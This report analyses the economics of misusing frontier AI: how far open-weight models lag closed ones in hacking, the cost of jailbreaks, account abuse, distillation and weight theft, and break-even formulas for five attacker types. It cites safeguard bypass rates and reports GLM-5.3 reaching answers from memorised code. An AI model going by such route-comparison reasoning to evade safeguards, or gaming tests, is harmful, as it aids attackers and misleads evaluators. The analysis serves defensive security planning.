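Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

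For each day, Epoch looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. Test scores are noisy, so Epoch recalculated its index many times from random samples of the results and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous, because an open model can lose 94% of the comparisons and still pass. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5, so under the stricter rule Kimi K2.6 was at least six months behind by late May.

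Epoch thinks the true lag may be even longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The index also leaves out models that developers have not released.

The lag between open and closed models changes daily, and what matters to an attacker is its length on the day they need a model. Using an index from Artificial Analysis, Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. If a new best open model arrives two months behind and the next one takes three months to appear, the lag grows from two months to five and averages three and a half.

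According to Raschka, most other flagship open models since 2024 were two to six months behind when they were released. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Ergo, the leading American open model, was released on 1 December 2026.

In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of task each could complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, the lag would shrink by about 0.4 months every month and disappear within a year. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the releases that Raschka lists don't show the lag shrinking steadily.

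### The lag in hacking

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), puts two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

It gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. Some need only a technical background, and eight need ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, and V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

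AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks. Attacking the one it describes from start to finish requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in hacking, so DeepSeek's lag on this test is more than seven months. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, which may make them look slightly weaker than they are.

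The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers an April 2026 study by the firm Lyptus Research, which found open models about 5.7 months behind. Since 2024, the length of hacking task a model can handle has doubled in the same amount of time, so an open model could manage tasks about half as long as the best closed one. Extra computing can make up for some of this gap. Lyptus found that giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens lengthened the tasks it could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5, though that is a closed model. In AISI's network test, the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

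In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned in July that its figures couldn't predict whether open models would make similar jumps. By September, five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic believed that one had. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, can build complete attacks on its own. In tests on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference could easily be due to chance.

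The security company Irregular also found GLM-5.3 strong. The model completed three of Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios, the best result the company had recorded for an open model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular found that in roughly 80% of the successful flaw-finding runs it examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Its scores on well-known software may therefore overstate its performance on software it has never seen, although Irregular saw the same behavior in closed models.

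*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, 16 October 2026) gives the latest dated estimate, placing GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI explained in June that the index behind this figure uses about fifteen tests, mostly of how well a model can turn a flaw into an attack. Barry's estimate may agree with Anthropic's result, since Mythos Preview was about six months old by mid-October.

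| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | April 2026 | Length of hacking task | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2, longer for V4-Pro |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of general task | 4.4 months |
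| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking, mostly building attacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

### A stolen copy on the same clock

Let g be the lag in months, a the age of the stolen model when the thief gets it (counted from its public release), and s the time the thief needs to get it running. Then

months of lead over open models = g − a − s

The next table uses lags of four and seven months and allows one month for setup. It also divides the earlier example's average cost of $40 million per successful theft by the months of lead gained.

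| When the thief gets the copy | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before release | 6 months ($6.7 million a month) | 9 months ($4.4 million a month) |
| On release day | 3 months ($13.3 million a month) | 6 months ($6.7 million a month) |
| Two months after release | 1 month ($40 million a month) | 4 months ($10 million a month) |
| Four months after release | None | 2 months ($20 million a month) |

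A service that stole a model on release day and wanted to stay ahead of open models for a year would need four thefts at the shorter lag, costing $160 million, or two at the longer lag, costing $80 million. Later thefts would be cheaper if the first break-in left a way back in.

The thief has to use the copy soon. A year after its release, the stolen model is a year behind the closed frontier, while free models are only four or seven months behind and so a better choice. If writing the software to run the stolen model takes a year, as in the earlier estimate, the thief would have to start before the theft to finish while the model still had a lead.

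A limit on outgoing data can also make a theft pointless, even if nobody notices it, because open-weight models may catch up before the copying finishes. Copying five terabytes at one megabyte per second takes 58 days, about half of a four-month lead. At 100 kilobytes per second, it takes 1.6 years, longer than either lead.

### When a few months are worth a lot

The calculation treats every month of lead as equally valuable, but a hacker can do a lot in a short time. While only selected companies could use Mythos Preview, they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A thief with the same weights could have searched for the same flaws. Each flaw stays useful after the open models catch up, until somebody else finds and fixes it. At the broker's prices quoted earlier, six to eight secret ways into an iPhone would repay a $40 million theft, although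 few of a model's findings would be worth as much as those.

Speed matters even more when a fix is already public. Software makers often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study it in the meantime. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. A few days can decide whether such an attack succeeds, but a model that anyone can download can already work fast enough, so stealing a better one would add little for this job.

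Defenders may also make poor use of the lag. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities openly, thinks attackers move faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

The argument is weaker for slow projects. A state weapons programme that takes five years gains little from being four months ahead of the open models in its first year. AISI warns against applying its hacking figures to other abilities, so they can't be used to estimate how far open models lag in weapons-related biology.

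### What an average lag can hide

An open model can be close to the frontier overall but far behind in the skill an attacker wants. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure but far behind the frontier in hacking. According to The Decoder, it still did better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had judged "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" in that skill. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind in September, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

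Open models can also outperform closed ones. The Israeli security company A Security built new web applications with planted flaws, which no model could have seen in training, and used seven models to attack them. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* (November 2026). It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. These prices exclude part of the system, and the test included none of Anthropic's models. Still, an attacker would have had no reason to jailbreak or steal any of the closed models tested for this job.

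Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag also count from public release, but a developer may have had an unreleased model at the same level months earlier. A thief who steals that model gains those extra months of lead, as in the top row of the table above.

### If open releases stop

The argument holds only while developers keep publishing better weights, as does Uren's (2026) claim in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. If every developer stopped publishing weights today, the lag would grow by a month every month. A lag of three months in December 2026 would be 15 months a year later, and a theft would give the attacker a much longer lead.

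Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who believed this was a first for a Chinese lab. But Z.ai later published the weights, and the model's safeguards were weak. Anthropic's testers got past them in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, and the model refused none of Irregular's tasks.

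Companies could also stop releasing open weights for financial reasons. According to Tom's Hardware, closed models took 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, between May and September 2025. A company that gives its best model away may eventually sell it instead. Tighter limits on distillation could also slow some open developers. For now, Amazon's release of Ergo in December 2026 suggests that large American companies still see a reason to publish weights.

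### The bill for running an open model

Open models are free to download but expensive to run well. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and vLLM's developers call for at least eight NVIDIA GB300 chips to run it. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A criminal with one ordinary graphics card therefore faces a lag of more than four months. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for such a card match the frontier within a year.

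This cost barely affects the comparison with theft, because a thief also has to run the stolen model on similar hardware. It matters more in the comparison with account abuse, where the provider supplies the machines, but an attacker can rent an open model from a hosting company. At the developers' own prices, one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The host can see the requests, though, so the attacker loses some of the privacy that made the open model attractive.

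### What offenders seem to use

The public record shows offenders using both open-weight and closed models. Anthropic's banned accounts, the espionage campaign that used Claude and the trade in stolen keys show that many offenders want closed models, even state-backed groups that could easily run open-weight ones themselves. The espionage group chose Claude in September 2025, when AISI still measured open-weight models as six to ten months behind closed ones in hacking. A similar group might choose differently now that the gap has narrowed.

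Other offenders described earlier, such as the operator of Mali's surveillance system, run models they control. Some, like the Chinese defence researcher, use both kinds. Others, like the operators who sent their attack agent to Symantec's decoy, use whatever models they can reach.

These cases can't show which kind is more common. Suppose 100 offenders use AI, half through accounts and half on their own machines, and the providers catch one in five of the account holders. The public would hear of ten offenders, all using accounts. There also seems to be no reliable count of offenders who use no AI.

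The burst of serious software flaws disclosed in October 2026, which some called "Black October", doesn't settle the question either. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took it as a sign that the cyber risks of AI had begun to appear, but his best guess was that it came from people stepping up their efforts to find and patch flaws. A disclosed flaw is also not evidence of which model, if any, an attacker used.

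Legitimate developers, whose model use is better documented than that of offenders, use both open-weight and closed models. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, according to Tom's Hardware, although closed models had taken nearly all the revenue there a year earlier. Mozilla's chief technology officer says that developers decide task by task whether a closed model is worth paying for. Offenders who pay for their own tokens may do the same, but those with stolen keys have less reason to economise.

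## Which route is cheapest for which attacker?

Accounts have the lower fixed cost, but theft can have the lower running cost, so the cheaper route depends on how much work the attacker wants to do. Setting the two total costs equal gives the amount of work beyond which theft becomes cheaper.

### The formula

For an attacker who uses accounts,

total cost = F + N × (c + R ÷ L)

where F is the cost of a working jailbreak, N the number of tokens the attacker uses, c the price per token, R the cost of replacing a banned account, and L the number of tokens an account serves before the ban. For a thief,

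total cost = S ÷ p + N × r

where S is the cost of one attempt, p its chance of success, and r the cost per token of running the stolen model. Dividing S by p gives the average cost of a successful theft, as in the earlier examples.

The evidence for these terms varies a lot in quality:

| Term | Range | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|
| F, a working jailbreak | $102 to over $14,200 | The July 2026 tests by Timm and colleagues |
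| c, a million tokens | About $1 to $7.20 | Qian's reseller prices and the list prices of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| R, a new account | $2 to $200 | Prices for false identities, mostly from Kasada |
| L, tokens before a ban | About 2 million | Anthropic's figures on distillation, at an assumed 3,000 tokens per exchange |
| S, one attempt | $200,000 to $10 million | An assumed added cost for a well-equipped state, and RAND's budget ceiling for an ordinary state operation |
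| p, chance of success | Unknown | Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025 |
| r, a million tokens on one's own server | $2.10 to $896 | Digital Matters' server rent, for a full server and for a single user |

The prices for c assume a program that reads eight tokens for each one it writes.

The two totals are equal when

F + N × (c + R ÷ L) = S ÷ p + N × r

Moving everything that contains N to one side and dividing gives the break-even volume:

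N = (S ÷ p − F) ÷ (c + R ÷ L − r)

The numerator is the thief's extra upfront cost, and the denominator is what the thief saves on each token.

Suppose an attempt to steal the weights costs $10 million and succeeds one time in five, so a successful theft costs $50 million on average. Suppose also that a jailbreak costs $15,000, just above the floor that Timm and colleagues report for the two best-defended models. Theft then costs $49,985,000 more than a jailbreak. If the thief saves $5 per million tokens, it takes about 10 trillion tokens to recover the difference.

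A saving of $5 per million tokens is plausible. The attacker in the table pays about $7.20 at list price, which leaves $2.20 for running the stolen copy on a busy server. The price of the jailbreak barely affects the break-even volume, which would fall only to 9.8 trillion tokens if the jailbreak cost $1 million instead of $15,000.

Stealing the weights saves money only if running the model costs less per token than using accounts. It can easily cost more. An attacker who buys tokens from a reseller at one yuan per dollar pays about $1 per million, less than the $2.20 a thief pays to run the model. A thief who rents a whole server for one person pays hundreds of dollars per million, far more than any account costs.

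For an employee who copies the file at almost no expense, S ÷ p is close to zero, so theft is cheaper from the first token if the copy is also cheaper to run. If the copy costs $5 more per million tokens to run, the extra expense cancels the $15,000 saved by not paying for a jailbreak after three billion tokens.

### Could anyone use 10 trillion tokens?

A single user receiving 40 tokens a second would need almost 8,000 years to reach the break-even volume of 10 trillion tokens. Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD cost about $20,000. That buys roughly 2.8 billion tokens at $7.20 per million, so the break-even volume equals about 3,600 such searches. Producing 10 trillion tokens in a year would take about 19 of the eight-chip servers described earlier, running at full speed.

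No known attacker has come close to getting 10 trillion tokens through accounts. The Alibaba campaign, the largest known, made 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days. At that rate, reaching 10 trillion tokens would take about 14 years if each exchange used 3,000 tokens, or about two years if each used 22,000. The formula doesn't include this practical limit. An attacker who needs enough tokens to justify a $50 million theft probably couldn't get them through accounts, so at that price the running cost alone is rarely a good reason to steal the weights.

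### A state that already has the tools

The answer changes if an attempt costs much less than $10 million, as it may for a state that reuses its tools and teams. States have invested heavily in both. RAND cites a 2020 US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations and $2.6 billion for training. It also cites a remark by the FBI director that implied China has more than 175,000 hackers. An ordinary state operation in RAND's scheme uses 100 people, about 0.06 percent of that workforce.

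The next table keeps the one in five chance and the $15,000 jailbreak, and changes the other two numbers:

| Cost of one attempt | Saving of $1 per million tokens | Saving of $5 | Saving of $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50 trillion tokens | 10 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| $1 million | 5 trillion | 1 trillion | 250 billion |
| $200,000 | 985 billion | 197 billion | 49 billion |

The $1 column applies to an attacker who buys tokens from a reseller at a little over half off. The $20 column applies when the provider makes each new account cost $30 and closes it after two million tokens, which adds $15 per million. Better account checks therefore make stealing the weights look more attractive to an attacker capable of it.

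At $200,000 per attempt and a $5 saving, the break-even volume is 197 billion tokens, or about 70 searches like the OpenBSD one. A large intelligence service could plausibly need that many. However, the $200,000 covers only the added expenses of an attempt, and the same 100 people could have spent the year breaking into something else.

### Where the other routes fit

The formula compares two ways of using the same closed model. An attacker who uses an open-weight model instead pays only the running cost, N × r, plus a small amount to remove the model's refusals. If the open-weight model is the same size as the stolen one, using it costs less than theft at every volume.

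A distiller pays D + N × r, where D is the cost of the collected answers and the extra training. For a campaign of Alibaba's size, D is an estimated $1.7 million to $7 million, so distillation also costs less than a $50 million theft at every volume, but the distiller gets only an imitation of the model.

### Five attackers

The token counts in this table are assumptions that show the scale of each job.

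| Attacker | Tokens needed | Cheapest route | What it lacks | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | 20 million | Open-weight model from a hosting company, about $17 | The newest abilities, and someone to check the answers | A task that only a frontier model can do |
| Fraud group | 5 billion | Open-weight model on a rented server, about $10,500 | Little that fraud needs | A scam in which a better model earns much more, or free stolen keys |
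| Terrorist group seeking weapons help | 15 million | Open-weight model, for a small part of the group's budget | Reliable expertise, materials and a laboratory | Open models without the dangerous knowledge, or a sympathiser inside an AI company |
| State service wanting secret hacking tools | 277 billion | Open-weight model on its own computers, about $600,000 | Four to seven months of progress in hacking | A longer lag, or existing access to a developer's network |
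| State speeding up its own AI development | 86 billion or more | Distillation into its own model, $1.7 million to $7 million | The original's full ability, and skills the provider blocks | Better detection of distillation, or a need for the original itself |

**The lone amateur** has up to $1,000 and several days, by RAND's definition. At Mistral's prices for its open-weight model, $1,000 buys more than a billion tokens, so money doesn't limit their use of it. They can't afford even a $200,000 theft attempt. Amateurs may still do serious damage. Anthropic said in September 2026 that AI lets people working alone run state-level hacking campaigns (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*). An amateur who needs a frontier model for this would do better with a $60-a-month resold account than with any amount of hardware.

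**The fraud group** writes ten million messages of 500 tokens each. This costs about $10,500 on an open-weight model and $125,000 on Claude Opus 4.6 at list price, so the better model is worth buying only if it brings in at least $114,500 more. Stolen keys could eliminate the token bill, though the group would have to keep replacing them. The group hardly needs a jailbreak because the messages look ordinary. It would have to run 2,000 campaigns of this size to reach the 10 trillion tokens at which stealing the weights breaks even.

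**The terrorist group** asks about 5,000 questions, so its token bill is a few hundred dollars even on a closed model. The jailbreak is the main cost of using accounts, and F is highest for weapons questions, where providers concentrate their filters. Using an account also risks exposure. If each request had a 1% chance of leading the provider to alert the police, 200 requests would carry an 87% chance of at least one alert.

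RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* places well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, with budgets of up to $1 million per operation. That might pay for one attempt at theft, with poor odds. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) contrasts cyberattacks, which need only a laptop, with weapons that require a laboratory or radioactive material. Getting the laboratory or material is a bigger obstacle for such a group than getting the model, whose better answers would help little without them.

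**The state hacking service** runs 100 searches the size of Anthropic's. These would cost about $2 million through accounts. With stolen weights, they would cost $50.6 million if each theft attempt costs $10 million, or $1.6 million if each costs $200,000. This is the only one of the five attackers for whom theft can cost less than using accounts. An open-weight model would cost even less, about $600,000, and is as private as stolen weights.

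The cheaper routes already appeal to state-linked hackers. The group in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case used accounts to access the model. In December 2026, US officials said they suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI hacking tool called Artex against several government agencies, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. China denies involvement. The FBI describes Artex as an open-source framework that automates the stages of a break-in. It also says intruders using Artex sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet.

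Artex is the software around a model, and neither outlet identifies the model it used. The case therefore shows that capable hackers use free tools, but it doesn't show that an open-weight model was good enough. The FBI's alert also did not connect Artex to the government breaches.

**A state speeding up its own AI** gains most from whatever its researchers can build on. Distillers can learn from several companies' models at once, while a thief usually gets one company's model. A US advisory from September 2026 covered distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

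This state might also prefer to steal research methods. RAND reports that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a state that was a year behind could cut the cost of a $500 million training run to about $180 million by learning the newer methods. RAND's experts rated some ways of learning such methods, including through former employees and exposed passwords, as feasible even for amateurs.

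Theft makes more sense if the state wants the original model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a $50 million theft would cost a state far less than training its own. A state serving its whole population with a trillion tokens a day would reach the break-even volume of 10 trillion in ten days, but it would need about 5,400 advanced chips, which export controls make hard to buy.

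### Older economic models of attackers

The formula covers only costs, but criminals also care about income. Herley argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, a Microsoft Research paper from the early 2010s, that a criminal's average gain across all attacks, including failed ones, has to exceed the average cost. That cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. If each theft attempt costs $10 million and one in five succeeds, the stolen weights have to earn the thief more than $50 million plus the cost of running them.

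Herley's figures suggest that few fraudsters could earn that much. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently made its owners $2.7 million, about a twentieth of the cost of the theft. He also cites an estimate that all spammers together earned tens of millions of dollars a year. These figures are old, and criminals have since found a more profitable business in ransomware.

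Herley also explains why stolen goods are often worth less than they seem. Banks can reverse a fraudulent transfer once they discover it, so a thief with a stolen bank password has to recruit somebody to receive the money and pass it on in a form the bank can't recover. Recruitment, not password theft, limits the business. A gang that stole weights would face a similar problem, because it would need buyers with the hardware to run the model. If it demanded a ransom from the developer instead, it would need no buyers and would never have to run the model, so N would be zero and the break-even volume would be irrelevant.

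AI makes more kinds of fraud profitable by lowering the cost of each attempt. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim, and the attacker must succeed with one target in 20 to break even. The attacker therefore has to choose targets by signs that are 500 times more common among profitable victims than among others (10,000 ÷ 20). If a language model cuts the cost of each attempt to a tenth, one success in 200 is enough, and the signs need to be only 50 times more common.

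*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. Carlini and colleagues tested one part of this on half a million Enron emails. Language models found over 600 passwords, with fewer false positives than an older scanning tool that found slightly more than 300. The language models cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the tool. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the extra expense is worthwhile if a password is worth more than $0.40.

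A mass attacker can tolerate mistakes, since a 10% failure rate costs only about 10% of the income. This supports the fraud group's choice of a cheap open-weight model. A spy service with one important target can't offset a failure with successes elsewhere, so it has more reason to pay for the best model.

Carlini and colleagues left states out of their model because they thought the language models of early 2025 would add little to what states could already do. The espionage campaign later that year and the hacking ability of Mythos Preview have since made that judgement look dated.

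Herley's work is reassuring about ordinary internet users, but much less so about AI companies. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) asks why most users escape harm despite poor security. Herley's explanation is that a criminal who attacks millions of people needs a method that is profitable on average, so many methods that would work against one person are not worth using. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, also by Herley, argues that an attacker who spends effort on each victim needs targets that are easy to recognise and far more valuable than most. Frontier AI companies fit that description, and an attacker can choose whichever is easiest to steal from. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to protecting their weights from insiders and crime syndicates, while others have made no public commitment.

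Attackers may also keep using a method for longer than the formula predicts. Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that criminals put off building new attacks because the initial development cost is large. Their model predicts that mass attackers will exploit only one flaw per version of a program, favour easy flaws and be slow to use new ones. They found this pattern in a large set of recorded attacks. By the same logic, a group with a working jailbreak would probably keep using it well after another route became cheaper.

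According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, there have always been more software flaws than attackers had the people to exploit. If AI does more of that work, attackers will be able to use more tokens, and more of them could reach a break-even volume.

### What the formula leaves out

An attacker may be willing to pay extra for secrecy. If each theft attempt costs $10 million, stolen weights cost the state hacking service $48.6 million more than accounts. The service should choose theft over accounts only if hiding its targets from the provider and avoiding bans are worth that much to it. An open-weight model is just as secret and costs $600,000, so the extra $50 million for stolen weights buys only their lead over the open-weight model.

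**Urgency** favours accounts, because an attacker can open them the same day. If each theft attempt takes three months and the service makes them one after another, the average wait for a success is 15 months. By then its original target would be out of date, although it could aim for a newer model. Making several attempts at once is faster, but the developer is more likely to notice.

Punishment can outweigh every other cost. If a state believes that each theft attempt has a 10% chance of exposure, and that exposure would cost it $1 billion in sanctions and lost trade, the expected cost of each attempt rises by $100 million. The average cost of a successful theft then rises from $50 million to $550 million. Someone who abuses model access through an account usually risks a ban, and the police may be unable to reach an offender abroad. Terrorists are an exception, because a report to the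 authorities could end their plot.

The formula also assumes that the thief's attempts are independent. Five independent attempts, each with a one-in-five chance of success, give a 67% chance of at least one success. But if an attempt fails because the company has no weakness that this attacker can use, repeating it won't help. If every failure happened for that reason, four attackers in five would fail however often they tried, and a sensible one would stop after the first failure.

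Finally, attackers may misjudge their costs. An attacker who believes that each attempt has a one in two chance of success expects a $10 million operation to cost $20 million per theft. If the true chance is one in ten, the expected cost is $100 million, and the attacker will learn this only after several failures. Outsiders have little information for estimating this chance. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says RAND did the security reviews that Gupta describes and had no access to Anthropic's systems. The company also says it limits what it publishes about its controls so that attackers can't exploit the details. The uncertainty may deter a cautious attacker, but not one who wrongly expects an easy theft.

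## Do weak jailbreak defences make strong weight security pointless?

Theft costs so much more than the other routes that defending against it can look like a waste of money. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. An attacker takes the cheapest route that serves their purpose.
2. A jailbreak serves their purpose and costs hundreds of dollars, while a theft costs millions.
3. Stronger weight security makes theft more expensive and affects nothing else.

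If all of this is true, stronger weight security changes nothing, because it makes the weights harder to steal when no attacker was going to steal them anyway. This is a weakest-link argument, and anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its premises.

### The economics of the weakest link

The formal version comes from the study of public goods, which benefit everyone in a community whether or not they helped to provide them. Economists had usually assumed that a community gets the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered cases where it gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Hirshleifer (1985), in a short correction to that paper, writes the rule as

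X = min xᵢ

where X is what the community gets and xᵢ is what person i contributes. He found that people fall short of the ideal contribution by less under this rule than under the ordinary sum, because nobody can leave the work to others. He thought this helped to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems, whose reliability often depends on many people's work. He compares one kind of system to a city wall that protects the city only as well as its lowest point. Person i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, so they choose the effort xᵢ that maximises

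P(min(x₁, x₂)) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

where P is the chance that the system works. Suppose Anna would choose ten units of effort if only hers counted, and Ben would choose four. Anna gains nothing by going above Ben's four, so four is the most that either will do. They could also get stuck at any lower level, even zero, because neither gains by trying harder than the other. Varian expects them to settle on four, which both prefer to anything lower.

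Unlike Anna and Ben, an AI company controls both its safeguards and its network. It can move money from one to the other, so under the weakest-link rule it should strengthen whichever is weaker. Companies that sell similar models to one another's face the same problem as Anna and Ben.

Some security specialists reject the saying altogether. According to *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, well-designed secure systems are not chains, because engineers build in spare strength, as they do with planes and bridges. Timm and colleagues make the same comparison when they recommend several layers of safeguards. If three filters each miss 20% of harmful requests, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of such requests get past all three. (Real filters tend to miss the same requests, so the true figure would be higher.)

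This objection is right about layers on a single route, where each layer adds protection because an attacker has to get past all of them. But an attacker needs only one route, and someone who steals the weights doesn't have to get past the filters. The weakest-link rule is still a reasonable way to compare routes, as long as each one gives the attacker what they want.

### The smallest of three costs

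Suppose an attacker can find a jailbreak for $200, set up an open-weight model for $1,000 or steal a closed model's weights for $10 million, and that any of these would serve them equally well. They pay the smallest of the three costs. The table shows what happens when defenders raise some of them:

| What defenders do | Jailbreak | Open-weight model | Theft | What the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
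| Nothing | $200 | $1,000 | $10 million | $200 |
| Make theft ten times as expensive | $200 | $1,000 | $100 million | $200 |
| Make jailbreaks four times as expensive | $800 | $1,000 | $10 million | $800 |
| Make jailbreaks fifty times as expensive | $10,000 | $1,000 | $10 million | $1,000 |
| Make jailbreaks fifty times and theft ten times as expensive | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 million | $1,000 |

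The company gains nothing from its extra weight security. It also gains nothing from safeguards that push the price of a jailbreak above $1,000, because the attacker then switches to the open-weight model. This argument against weight security therefore applies to most spending on safeguards too.

Now suppose the attacker is an intelligence service that wants to use a withheld hacking model, secretly and for years. A recent example is GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding software flaws and building attacks on them. OpenAI opened it to a few vetted customers on 5 November 2026. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claims that its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. OpenAI also says the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux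 operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown.

Jailbreaking an ordinary account doesn't give access to such a model, however much the attacker spends. Open-weight models match it only after their developers catch up. An account obtained by deceiving the vetting team gives access that is neither secret nor lasting. That leaves theft, which costs the service $10 million, or $100 million if the developer makes it ten times as expensive. If the service values the model at $30 million, the higher cost would deter it from stealing the model.

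Both cases follow one rule:

attacker's cost = the smallest cost among the routes that meet the attacker's needs

Weight security affects the attacker when theft is the cheapest way to achieve their goal. The cost of a jailbreak matters only if a jailbreak could also achieve that goal.

### When the routes are only partly interchangeable

Many attackers could make do with any of the three routes but would gain more from some than from others. They should compare what each route is worth to them, less what it costs. These figures for a state hacking service are invented:

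| Route | Worth to the service | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken account | $3 million | $200 | About $3 million |
| Open-weight model | $2 million | $1,000 | About $2 million |
| Stolen weights | $15 million | $10 million | $5 million |

The service steals the weights, even though the jailbreak is 50,000 times cheaper. If the company raises the cost of theft to $13 million, the net gain from theft falls to $2 million and the service uses accounts instead. Weight security therefore changes what the service does, even though theft was never its only option.

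The result depends on how much more the stolen weights are worth. If they were worth only $4 million to the service, it would not pay $10 million for them, and further protection against this attacker would be wasted. Open-weight models that trail by a few months lower the value of stolen weights.

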